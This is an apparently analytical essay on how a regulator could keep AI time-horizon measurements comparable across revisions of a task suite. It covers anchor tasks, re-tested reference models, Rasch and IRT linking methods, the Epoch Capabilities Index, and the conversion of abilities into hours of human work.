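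Some testing programmes avoid relying on a chain of links between adjacent grades by also giving pupils in every grade the same scaling test, which covers all levels. For AI, this would be a fixed set of tasks, from a few minutes to several days long, that every model attempts alongside the current suite. It would connect distant versions directly, but only as long as the tasks stayed secret through years of repeated use.

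A regulator with a fixed threshold could also keep one band of tasks, say from 2 to 32 hours, to the same specification every year, with the same mix of lengths and types of work, and base the legal result on that band alone. Replacing tasks within the band would then come much closer to equating. Week-long tasks could form a separate upper level for tracking models far above the threshold, where a distortion in the scale would not change anyone's legal duties.

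### Who takes which version?

Linking two tests requires data that can separate a change in the tests from a change in the test-takers. The most direct way to get it is a single-group design, in which the same people take both tests. Virginia used one in 1997, when it replaced the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills with the Stanford 9 as its official school test. In some subjects, the contents differed too much for a meaningful link. In eighth-grade mathematics, 596 pupils' scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.81. The National Research Council reports that predictions based on the old test closely matched the new results statewide, but varied substantially between districts.

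Moses reports Dorans's recommendation that scores from two different tests be used as equivalents only if their correlation is at least 0.866, the level at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Virginia's correlation of 0.81 reduces the uncertainty by 41%. That may be good enough for a state average, but a legal threshold applies to one model at a time.

METR's January results would pass this check easily, because the logarithms of the time horizons have a correlation of 0.99 across the seven models with published results on both versions. Yet one model's time horizon fell by more than half and another's rose by 55%. The correlation is high because the time horizons range from a few minutes to about five hours, so both suites rank the far stronger models above the weaker ones. A high correlation of this kind is little help in placing a model that measures 7 or 9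 hours. Moses reports a similar problem in school testing, where links between tests differed from state to state even though the correlations between districts' average scores were 0.98 or higher.

When people cannot reasonably take both tests, examiners can split them at random into two groups and give each group one version. This equivalent-groups design needs large groups, because otherwise chance may put more of the strong test-takers in one of them. This could easily happen with 14 AI models split into two groups of seven.

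Many testing programmes give each version of an exam to that year's candidates and include some of the same questions in both versions. The AI equivalent of these shared questions is anchor tasks, which appear in both suites. Suppose last year's models had an average time horizon of 3 hours on the old suite, and this year's models average 6 hours on the new one. If the curve is fitted only to the anchor tasks, last year's models still average 3 hours, but this year's average 5. The models have therefore improved by a factor of 5/3, and the remaining factor of 6/5 comes from the change of tasks. The regulator would divide new results by 1.2 to express them on the old scale, so a new result of 9 hours would become 7.5 hours.

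### How many anchor tasks, and which ones?

Moses repeats a long-standing rule that anchors should number at least 20 questions or make up 20% of the test. Winsteps guidance gives five as a practical minimum for short tests, spread across the range of difficulty. It describes three as risky because one or two might malfunction. For a 20-question test, it also recommends using at most a quarter of the questions as anchors, since every reuse exposes them further.

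METR's January revision easily meets these rules, since 102 unchanged tasks make up 45% of the new suite. Another 13 tasks could serve as anchors. METR revised only their human times, so models' passes and fails on them remain comparable.

Far fewer shared tasks are available near the legal line. Version 1.0 had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, so at most 14 of the 31 such tasks in version 1.1 can be unchanged. Related tasks also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. METR's suite has about three tasks per family, so 20 anchors chosen as whole families would represent only about seven kinds of problem. A regulator would do better to apply the rule of 20 to families, and to task lengths around its line.

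The anchors should also resemble the rest of the suite. Suppose half of a suite is software work and half is cybersecurity, but all the anchors are software tasks. Last year's models had time horizons of 4 hours in both fields. This year's models reach 8 hours in software but still 4 in cybersecurity, so their time horizon on the whole suite is about 5.7 hours. On the anchors alone, it is 8 hours. The regulator would wrongly conclude that the new suite is half a doubling too hard and raise the 5.7-hour result to 8 hours, the level at which the law applies.

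According to Moses, the average difficulty of the anchor tasks should be close to that of the whole test, but their difficulties need not be as spread out. In a suite centred on 8-hour tasks, the regulator could therefore choose most of its anchors from tasks of about that length. The anchors would still have to cover each type of work in proportion to its share of the suite. Even a task that meets these criteria can distort the link between the two versions if its solution has leaked.

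### Re-testing frozen models

The single-group design is much easier to use with AI models than with people. A person who takes two exams may tire or learn something from the first that helps with the second. A frozen model keeps no memory of earlier runs, so a regulator can give it both versions in full, in any order and any number of times. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this advantage to put different sets of questions on one scale. Every model answers every question, so the same models connect all the sets, which is rarely possible with human test-takers.

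Using reference models also avoids the main weakness of anchor tasks, which is that a small group of tasks has to represent the rest, because the reference models attempt every task in both suites. But the regulator has to assume that the new tasks are harder or easier for other models by the same amount as for the reference models.

That assumption is easier to check with many models than with few. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests, with a final set of 5,067 questions. Each model answered each question once, in at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 800 words). By contrast, six runs on each of METR's 228 tasks come to 1,368 runs per model, and some of those tasks take people more than a day. For 14 models, that is about 19,000 runs. A regulator is therefore likely to have dozens of reference models at most, compared with the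 thousands of candidates who take a large exam.

Models from the same developer are also not independent of one another, since they often share training data and methods and so may find the same new tasks unusually easy. In METR's January comparison, time horizons rose by an average of 0.50 doublings for the two 2025 models from OpenAI, but by only 0.16 for the three from Anthropic. If a regulator used the OpenAI models to link the versions, a new result of 10 hours would become 7.1 hours on the old scale. With the Anthropic models, it would become 9.0 hours. The difference could be chance with so few models, but if a regulator drew a line at 8 hours, the choice of reference models could determine which side of it a result falls on.

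Winsteps recommends at least five shared test-takers (here, re-tested models), spread across the range of ability, and suggests plotting their results on one version against their results on the other. If the slope is close to 1, the regulator can convert results by adding a constant. Across all seven models in METR's comparison, the slope is 1.27 on a logarithmic scale, so a single constant would not work. Across the five 2025 models, it is 1.06. Five models are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests choosing reference models with time horizons within a few doublings of the legal threshold, instead of horizons ranging from seconds to days.

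### When reference models disappear

METR did not re-test all 33 models it had tested before. Some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR left out others because they were far behind the best models at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. It tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, just before each was withdrawn.

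These gaps matter more to a regulator, which may have to apply the law to such models while they are still on sale. The models it can still re-test may also be unrepresentative, for example if some developers withdraw old models sooner than others.

A regulator can keep testing open-weight models even after their developers withdraw them. The developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so the regulator can store a copy and run it for as long as it keeps compatible software. It can also run the tests on its own computers, without sending secret tasks to a developer. A panel of perhaps ten such models, from several developers and with time horizons of 2 to 32 hours, could connect many successive versions of the task suite.

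However, the best open-weight models may lag behind the best closed ones. Suppose the lag is six months and time horizons double every four months. The best open-weight model is then 1.5 doublings behind, so when the first closed model reaches 8 hours, the best open-weight model is at 2.8 hours. The regulator would have no open-weight reference model near the line just as the law began to apply. But with a fixed line, this problem is temporary. The best open-weight model would reach 8 hours six months later, and 16 hours four months after that. A researcher following the most capable models would face the same gap at every refresh.

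Until then, the regulator needs closed models on its panel. The law could require developers to keep the exact version of every officially measured model available for re-testing until the next refresh is complete, even if they stop selling it. A model can't serve as a reference if its developer updates it between the two tests.

The regulator should also keep the outcome of every run, because average scores alone can mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many AI tests on one scale using each model's average score on each test, since results for individual questions are often unavailable. The paper describes how splitting one test into two similar halves would double that test's weight without any change in the models' answers. With task-level records, a regulator can also check later whether a few faulty tasks distorted the link between versions, even if the models are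 no longer available.

### Combining the two

Anchor tasks can work where reference models fail, and vice versa. Anchor tasks let the regulator compare new models, including frontier models, with old ones it can no longer run, provided it kept the old models' results. But anchor tasks leak, and they may not represent the rest of the suite. Reference models can reveal a change in difficulty anywhere in the two suites, but they may not respond to new tasks the way the latest models do.

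Using both methods adds little work, because a panel that runs both suites in full will attempt the anchor tasks anyway. The regulator could then calculate the link once from the anchors and once from the panel. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, it could check each model's scores. A new model that does much better on the anchors than on other tasks of the same length and type may have trained on them, in which case the panel gives the better link. If the reference models score unusually high or low on the anchors compared with the rest of the suite, the anchors are probably a poor sample, and the regulator can choose different ones and recalculate the link.

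## How does item response theory put both versions on one scale?

Many large exam programmes use item response theory (IRT) to compare candidates who answered different questions. IRT uses a record of which test-takers passed which tasks to estimate every task's difficulty and every test-taker's ability on one scale. METR's curve-fitting estimates only ability from the results. It bases each task's difficulty on how long the task takes people, so it treats two tasks that take people equally long as equally hard for AI.

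If a new suite contains unusually easy 8-hour tasks, METR's formula lengthens the models' time horizons. An IRT fit could instead lower the estimated difficulty of those tasks and leave the models' estimated abilities unchanged, if anchor tasks or reference models connect the two versions.

### The Rasch formula and the two-parameter formula

The simplest IRT formula has one number for each task. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960:

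success probability = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%.

Under this formula, the ratio between two AI models' odds of success is the same on every task. If one model has an ability of 2 and another has an ability of 1, the stronger model's odds are 2.72 times the weaker model's. On a task of difficulty 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1 for the stronger model and 1 to 1 for the weaker one. On a task of difficulty 3, they are 0.37 to 1 and 0.14 to 1. So if the formula is right, a regulator can compare two models that attempted different tasks, as long as it knows how difficult those tasks were.

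The two-parameter formula adds a slope a for each task:

success probability = σ(a(θ − b))

A task with a steep slope separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. A shallow slope means success depends less on ability, perhaps because a lenient scorer lets some bad answers through.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research organisation combines many AI tests into one index, gives an example with whole tests instead of single tasks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore the better test for models near that level. WeirdML is more useful further away, where ARC-AGI scores are all close to 0% or 100%.

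Estimating the two-parameter formula's extra slopes takes more data. METR's suite would need 228 of them, and METR re-tested only 14 models in January. With so few models, a regulator would usually do better with the Rasch formula, even if some tasks do separate models more sharply than others.

### Where METR puts the slope

METR's formula, σ(β(log h − log t)), closely resembles the two-parameter formula, with the logarithm of the time horizon h in place of ability and the logarithm of human time t in place of difficulty. But the slope β varies by AI model, not by task as in the two-parameter formula.

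This matters because curves with different slopes cross, so which model is better depends on the length of the task. Suppose one model has a time horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a time horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 1. The first model succeeds less often than the second on one-hour tasks (82% against 93%) but more often on 24-hour tasks (31% against 12%). In the two-parameter formula, the more able model has the better chance of success on every task, as long as all slopes are positive.

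Fitting a separate slope for each model also lets failures on very short tasks affect that model's 50% time horizon, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. A refresh that changed only very short tasks could therefore move results near an 8-hour line by a different amount for each model.

If all models share one slope, a single number describes each model, and making a task harder lowers every model's log-odds of success by the same amount. If the slope also stays the same between versions, the regulator only has to work out how far to shift the scale. Using a common slope seems to lose little, since it gave the best predictions in METR's comparison of curves.

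### A scale with no natural zero

Both IRT formulas depend on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero should be. In the two-parameter formula, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

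Whoever fits the formula has to choose a zero and a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. In the current index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two separate fits can therefore give different numbers for the same task, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. The conversion has the same form as between temperature scales:

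b_old = A·b_new + B

θ_old = A·θ_new + B

a_old = a_new / A

A corrects for a difference in units and B for a difference in zero points. If A is 1, B is the link constant, which a regulator adds to new results to express them on the old scale.

A careless choice of zero point can make models' abilities appear to change when they haven't. Many programs set zero at the average difficulty of all tasks. If a regulator did this separately for each version and then added harder tasks, zero would represent a harder task than before, and every model's ability would appear to fall.

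Doublings of human time are a more natural unit for a time-horizon law than the unit of the Rasch formula. With the slope of 0.565 from the GPT-5 example, one Rasch unit equals 1/0.565, or 1.77 doublings. If difficulty is measured in log2 minutes, a task of difficulty 8 is as hard for AI as a typical task that takes people 2^8 minutes, or about 4.3 hours.

### Calculating the link from five anchors

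Suppose a regulator keeps five anchor tasks, fits the old and new versions separately and gets these difficulties in log2 minutes:

| Old difficulty | New difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 0.1 |

The anchor tasks haven't changed, but they appear harder on the new scale because the new tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest. The anchors' average difficulty is 6 on the old scale and 6.3 on the new one, so with A = 1 the link constant B is −0.3.

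A model that measures 9.1 on the new scale has a time horizon of 2^9.1 minutes, or about 9.1 hours. The link between the scales subtracts 0.3, so the model measures 8.8 on the old scale, or 7.4 hours. If legal duties began at 8 hours (8.91 in log2 minutes), the model's developer would have them only if the regulator didn't apply the link.

The regulator could also estimate A. The mean/sigma method chooses A and B so that the anchors have the same average and the same spread on both scales:

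A = standard deviation of old difficulties / standard deviation of new difficulties

B = average old difficulty − A × average new difficulty

For the five anchors, this gives A = 1.026 and B = −0.46. The model at 9.1 then converts to 8.87, or 7.8 hours. Stretching the scale by less than 3% adds almost half an hour because the model is well above the hardest anchor, a 4.3-hour task on the old scale. Five anchors are too few to estimate A very precisely. If both versions use the same slope and unit of time, A = 1 is a reasonable default, though the regulator should check it with anchors on both sides of the line.

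The same formulas work with reference models, using their abilities in place of task difficulties. For the seven models in METR's published January comparison, the mean/sigma method gives A = 0.79 and B = 1.25, which would convert a new result of 9.1 hours to 5.7 hours on the old suite. Using only the five 2025 models gives A = 0.94 and B = 0.10, which converts the same result to 6.9 hours. With A fixed at 1, those five give about 7.5 hours. The 5.7-hour figure depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4 with time horizons of a few minutes, so it would be hard to defend in a decision that depends on an 8-hour threshold.

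Anyone with a calculator can check a mean/sigma link, which helps if a developer challenges the result in court. The method is also symmetric, unlike regression. But it treats every estimated difficulty as equally reliable. If only one model in twenty passes a task, the estimate of its difficulty is very rough, and if none does, a fit without further assumptions gives no finite estimate. Such extreme tasks also have the most influence on the spread of difficulties, and therefore on A.

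### Matching whole curves

Two other methods compare predicted success rates instead of difficulties. Tomokazu Haebara proposed one in 1980. For a range of abilities, it calculates the probability of success on each anchor from the old fit and again from the converted new fit. It then chooses A and B to minimize the sum of the squared differences.

Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord published the other method in 1983. It adds up the success probabilities of all the anchors to get the number that a test-taker of a given ability is expected to pass. It then chooses A and B so that this expected number agrees as closely as possible between the two fits.

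For example, suppose a model is exactly at the 8-hour line and every task has a slope of 0.565. Under the five old difficulties, its predicted score is 4.05 of the five anchors. With A = 1, the new difficulties give the same predicted score when B is about −0.28. The model at 9.1 would then convert to 7.5 hours, close to the 7.4 hours from the simple average. The two results differ slightly because the harder anchors count for more here. A model at the line will pass the easiest anchor anyway, so an error in that anchor's difficulty hardly changes the predicted score.

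A badly estimated task difficulty at the edge of the range therefore affects both curve methods less than it affects mean/sigma. The regulator can also choose which abilities to compare. If a law sets an 8-hour threshold, the regulator could compare the curves only for models with time horizons between, say, 4 and 16 hours, and accept a worse match for models far from the threshold.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in Stocking and Lord's method. If one anchor looks half a doubling harder after conversion and a similar one looks half a doubling easier, the expected total barely changes. Haebara's method counts both mismatches, so it is better for detecting changes in individual anchors. The cancellation does no harm to a result that depends on the whole suite, but it can hide a problem that will matter if the regulator keeps one of the two anchors and retires the other at the next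 refresh.

### Fitting both versions together

A regulator can avoid calculating A and B by fitting the results from both versions together. This joint calibration gives each anchor task a single difficulty, which puts the old and new results on one scale.

Joint calibration uses all the data, so it would place the 19 models that METR didn't re-test in January on the same scale as the new ones, even if nobody can run the old models any more. Those 19 models have results on the old suite, including its 102 unchanged tasks. We would still have to assume that the change of test software made little difference to their results.

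The drawback is that old results can change. Epoch AI fits its index jointly and warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed. That is acceptable in a research index, but in law, a developer whose model measured 7.9 hours last year could learn that it now measures 8.1 because the regulator tested another company's model.

Calibration with fixed anchors prevents this. The regulator keeps the anchors' old difficulties, here 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and estimates only the difficulties of the new tasks and the abilities of the newly tested models. New results are then on the old scale, and published results don't change. But any errors in the old difficulties remain, and if an anchor's solution has leaked, the ability estimates will be too high for models that memorized it.

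The anchor with an old difficulty of 7 has a difficulty of 7.2 in the new data after a shift of −0.3. A joint fit would put it between those values, depending on how much data each version contributed, while a fit with fixed anchors would keep it at 7. If later versions also gave 7.2, a regulator with fixed anchors would be using a value that it had good reason to think was wrong.

Fixed anchors seem the better choice for official results, because developers need to know that a published result will not change. The regulator should still fit each new version separately, because only a separate fit gives each anchor a second estimate. Without that second estimate, the regulator could not see that an anchor's estimate had changed from 7 to 7.2.

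### IRT on METR's own tasks

Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's time horizons, starting with METR's formula and a common slope for all AI models. Their first alternative keeps the common slope but replaces the straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve.

Their fuller model is a Rasch-type IRT model, which adds the deviations in difficulty for task families and individual tasks. The family deviations replace METR's rule of giving less weight to tasks from large families, because the model estimates how much related tasks are hard or easy together.

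The fuller statistical model also includes a correlation between repeated runs of the same task, to avoid counting the same evidence several times. If each run were an independent draw at the probability on the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. An AI model that passes a task once will usually pass it again, so six runs of one task provide much less evidence than one run each of six different tasks.

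Nguyen and Fithian, like METR, tested predictions on omitted task families, about a fifth of the 79 at a time. They made twelve comparisons, using four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. The common slope beat METR's separate slopes in eleven of them, and both new statistical models beat the straight-line model with a common slope in all twelve.

This test resembles a refresh, when a regulator tests models on task families that were not used in the earlier fit. It is easier in one respect, because the omitted families came from the same suite as the rest. It therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be if the new tasks involved a different kind of work.

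Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three fitted curves are nearly the same, so a regulator with an 8-hour threshold would gain little today from replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. It would gain more from estimating a separate difficulty for each task, because anchor-based linking compares those difficulties.

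Nguyen and Fithian also compared the abilities from their fuller statistical model with METR's published time horizons. After they chose the zero and unit that gave the closest match, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's simpler method seems to recover something very close to a Rasch ability, so a regulator could switch to IRT and keep the picture of AI progress familiar from METR's chart.

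The match is this close partly because both sets of numbers come from the same passes and failures. The two methods can still differ enough to matter at a legal threshold. If the logarithms of the time horizons have a standard deviation of 3 doublings, an R² of 0.996 allows a typical difference of 0.19 doublings between the methods, which is enough to turn 7.4 hours into 8.4.

The paper also describes a two-step approach, first fitting the Rasch formula without human times and then relating the resulting difficulties to human time. This predicted results nearly as well as the new statistical models. It would suit a regulator, which could link two versions using only passes and failures, so mistakes in the human times of new tasks would not distort the link. Nobody has yet shown how well this works across a real change of suite, because Nguyen and Fithian fitted only one version.

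### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The largest attempt to put different AI tests on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which fitted a two-parameter formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. The fit can still put all the models and tests on one scale because the tests have many models in common, and the paper left out models with scores on three tests or fewer.

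The resulting abilities agree fairly well with METR's measurements. The paper fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that also had time horizons, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual tests that had enough data. IRT can apparently put very different tests on a common scale, but this agreement is far too loose to distinguish a 7-hour time horizon from a 9-hour one.

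The paper also warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high. Few models do well on those tests, so most scores are near zero, where the curve is almost flat and a wide range of difficulties fits equally well. A regulator that added 40-hour tasks would have the same problem. It could score models on those tasks immediately, but it should wait until several models pass some of them before using the tasks as anchors.

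In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best estimate. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI now publishes the average of each range and a 90% interval.

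Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on this scale, because Epoch AI defines the scale by fixing them at 130 and 150. Every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to those two. This is harmless for models between them but less so for models further out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between the two fixed models. If the fit overestimated the distance between the fixed models by 10%, the record would come out about 2 points too low. A regulator that defined its scale by two models should choose one on each side of the legal line and never replace them. Epoch AI, however, says it may revisit its own choice.

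*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticizes how the new method treats perfect scores. Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so before fitting, it changes scores of 100% to 99.9% and scores of 0% to 0.1%.

The formula shows why that choice can matter. An expected score of 99.9% corresponds to log-odds of 6.9, and one of 99% to log-odds of 4.6. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a model needs an ability 33 points above the test's difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for one of 99%. The cut-off can therefore change the ability that a perfect score suggests by 11 points. The effect on the final index would be smaller, because the fit combines several tests and allows for noise in each.

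Besides the problem of clipping, nearly perfect scores give less precise estimates of a model's ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on a very hard set of mathematics problems places a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% on the same set places it at 176, give or take 4. The margin is wider at 95% because few problems are left that could distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

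A regulator that has recorded every pass and failure does not need to clip anything, because IRT can use those outcomes directly. But if a model passes every task, its best-fitting ability is infinite, and any finite estimate comes from the assumptions built into the fit. The only real remedy is to include enough hard tasks that models near the threshold still fail some of them.

### Can one number describe uneven abilities?

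All of these methods give each model a single ability, even though AI models are good at different things. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests alone.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found similar patterns in its own prediction errors. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The paper cites an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. One is general capability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

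Uneven abilities are a problem for linking when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a suite is half software engineering and half cybersecurity, and a model's overall result is roughly the weighted average of its results in the two fields. One model scores 9.4 in software and 8.4 in cybersecurity, in log2 minutes, and another scores the reverse. Both average 8.9, or just under 8 hours. If a refresh raises the share of software tasks to 70%, the model that is better at software rises to 9.1 log2 minutes (9.1 hours) and the other falls to 8.7 (6.9 hours). No single value of B can correct both results, because the first needs to come down by 0.2 and the second needs to go up by 0.2.

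Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

success probability = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ measure how much a task depends on each ability, and d is related to its difficulty. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, used this approach in September 2026. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 tests, six of reasoning and ten of safety. Without information about what each test was supposed to measure, the fit found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

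Some tests did not measure what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety test, depended much more on general reasoning. On WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking, models with stronger reasoning scored lower, because the test rewards refusing to answer or not knowing. A one-dimensional fit that assumes more able models always do better would give wrong results for such questions.

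These results are strong evidence against putting unlike tests on one scale, but weaker evidence against a single scale for time horizons, because Ai2 deliberately combined safety with reasoning, while METR's tasks are nearly all software work with automatic scoring. Nguyen and Fithian say that a valid time horizon requires, among other conditions, that one ability value per model and one difficulty value per task be adequate, but they assume this condition holds and do not test it. METR's January results give some reason to doubt it, because the average rise was three times as large for OpenAI's 2025 models as for Anthropic's.

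A regulator could switch to multidimensional IRT, but linking would become much harder. With two abilities, the fit doesn't determine the directions of the axes, the zero or the units. In one of Ai2's fits, for instance, a lower number on the safety dimension meant a safer model. Converting between two such scales takes six numbers instead of just A and B. A panel of ten reference models could hardly provide enough data to estimate all six well enough to decide a close case.

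A simpler option would be to keep one scale and the same mix of tasks every year, so that models that are better at some types of work than others keep roughly the same advantages and disadvantages. The regulator could also check the fit's errors by developer and by type of work. If one company's models regularly did better than predicted on the newly added tasks, a single link constant would be wrong for that company.

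The other option is to use a separate scale for each field, as Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Each scale would need its own anchors, and the best model in one field could be far from the best in another. The legislature would also have to decide how to treat a model that measures 10 hours in cybersecurity and 6 in software. If the law is meant to cover models that are dangerous in only one field, it should apply when a model crosses the threshold in any field, because a low score in one field could pull the average below the threshold despite a dangerous score in another.

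## How is a linked score turned back into hours of human work?

Linking places a new model's ability on the old scale, but ability has no unit, and the hypothetical law's threshold is 8 hours. The earlier linking examples used log2 minutes, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To convert abilities into hours, a regulator has to find out how difficulty actually rises with task length.

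### Three steps from ability to hours

Nguyen and Fithian break the conversion into three steps. An IRT fit first estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model from the passes and fails. The analyst then fits a curve f through the tasks' difficulties and human times, so that f(t) is the average difficulty of tasks that take people a time t. Finally, the analyst reads the curve backwards, looking up the human time at which the average task is just hard enough to give the model an even chance. Under the Rasch formula, a model has an even chance when difficulty equals its ability θ, so the time horizon is

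h = f⁻¹(θ)

Suppose the curve on the old scale gives these average difficulties, in Rasch units:

| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

A new model has an ability of 3.2 on the new scale, and the link constant is −0.3, so its ability on the old scale is 2.9. That is one sixth of the way from 2.8 (8 hours) to 3.4 (16 hours), which gives a time horizon of 8 × 2^(1/6), or 9.0 hours. If the regulator left out the link constant and looked up 3.2 on the old curve, it would get 12.7 hours.

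An 80% horizon is harder to calculate than a 50% horizon because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every task were as hard as the curve predicts, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours on this scale. If difficulties vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 2 doublings, the 80% horizon falls to just over an hour. The 50% horizon stays at 8 hours because the harder and easier tasks balance out at 50%.

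Nguyen and Fithian cite as a precedent the Lexile scale, which schools have long used to rate readers and texts on one scale. It ties a text's difficulty to features anyone can check, such as sentence length. In both cases, an outside measure gives meaning to the ability score. That measure is much easier to obtain for reading, because a computer can count the words in a sentence and get the same answer every time, while a regulator has to pay people to find out how long a task takes, and their times will differ.

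The conversion also requires that human time predicts difficulty for AI reasonably well. It does on METR's software tasks when the whole range is considered together. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. A regulator that added such tasks to its suite could still estimate their difficulty and use them to measure ability, but it could not use their human times to convert that ability into hours.

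### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve for METR's suite is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Using the curve to convert a height into a time is risky in that range, because a small change in height corresponds to a large change in time.

Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.1 Rasch units each time task length doubles in the flat stretch, compared with 0.6 around 8 hours. An error of 0.2 units in the link would raise a model's time horizon from 8 hours to 10.1 hours, but it would raise a weaker model's from 5 minutes to 20 minutes. If the curve were completely flat there, the weaker model would have no definite time horizon, since every task length in the stretch would fit its ability equally well.

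A large difference in minutes can therefore reflect only a small difference in success rates. Nguyen and Fithian compared models' predicted success rates on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At every length, the gap in success rate between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon was much smaller than the gaps for other jumps of similar size. For some of the six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95% confidence intervals.

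A legislature could hardly enforce a 10-minute threshold under these conditions. The flat stretch can cause problems even for an 8-hour threshold if a regulator calculates its link from the time horizons of weak reference models, because those horizons can jump when the models' abilities have barely changed. It is safer to link the abilities first and then convert to hours.

### Will the curve continue past 30 hours?

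METR's version 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite well beyond that. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the nearly straight line, and they sketched a hypothetical curve that changes shape beyond one day.

The curve could flatten if a two-week task mostly consists of more of the same kinds of steps as a one-week task, and so is little harder. It could also steepen if small mistakes pile up until the model can no longer recover.

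With a straight-line fit, adding very long tasks can change which models are measured as crossing an 8-hour line. Suppose the regulator adds tasks of 32, 64 and 128 hours to those in the table above, with average difficulties of 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. The true curve now rises by 0.6 per doubling of task length up to 16 hours and by 0.2 after that. A straight line fitted to all eight points rises by 0.44 per doubling and reaches a difficulty of 2.8 at 11.3 hours, although tasks of that difficulty take people 8 hours. A model with a true time horizon of 7 hours would be measured at 9.4 hours. Its developer would then have new duties because the regulator had added tasks at least four times as long as the 8-hour line.

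A flexible curve would avoid this error, as would a straight line fitted only to tasks of, say, 2 to 32 hours, but the regulator would first have to notice the bend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that checks on a straight-line statistical model will not detect it. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which a regulator could do at every refresh.

The plot will be least reliable for the longest tasks, where the regulator most needs it, until enough models pass some of them. The human times are also least reliable for these tasks.

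### How well does anyone know the human times?

After METR (2026) revised its suite in January, 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had measured human times, down from 6 of 14 before. The November results also rely mostly on estimates. Relying on estimates is hard to avoid because a single timed attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled professional a full week and may fail.

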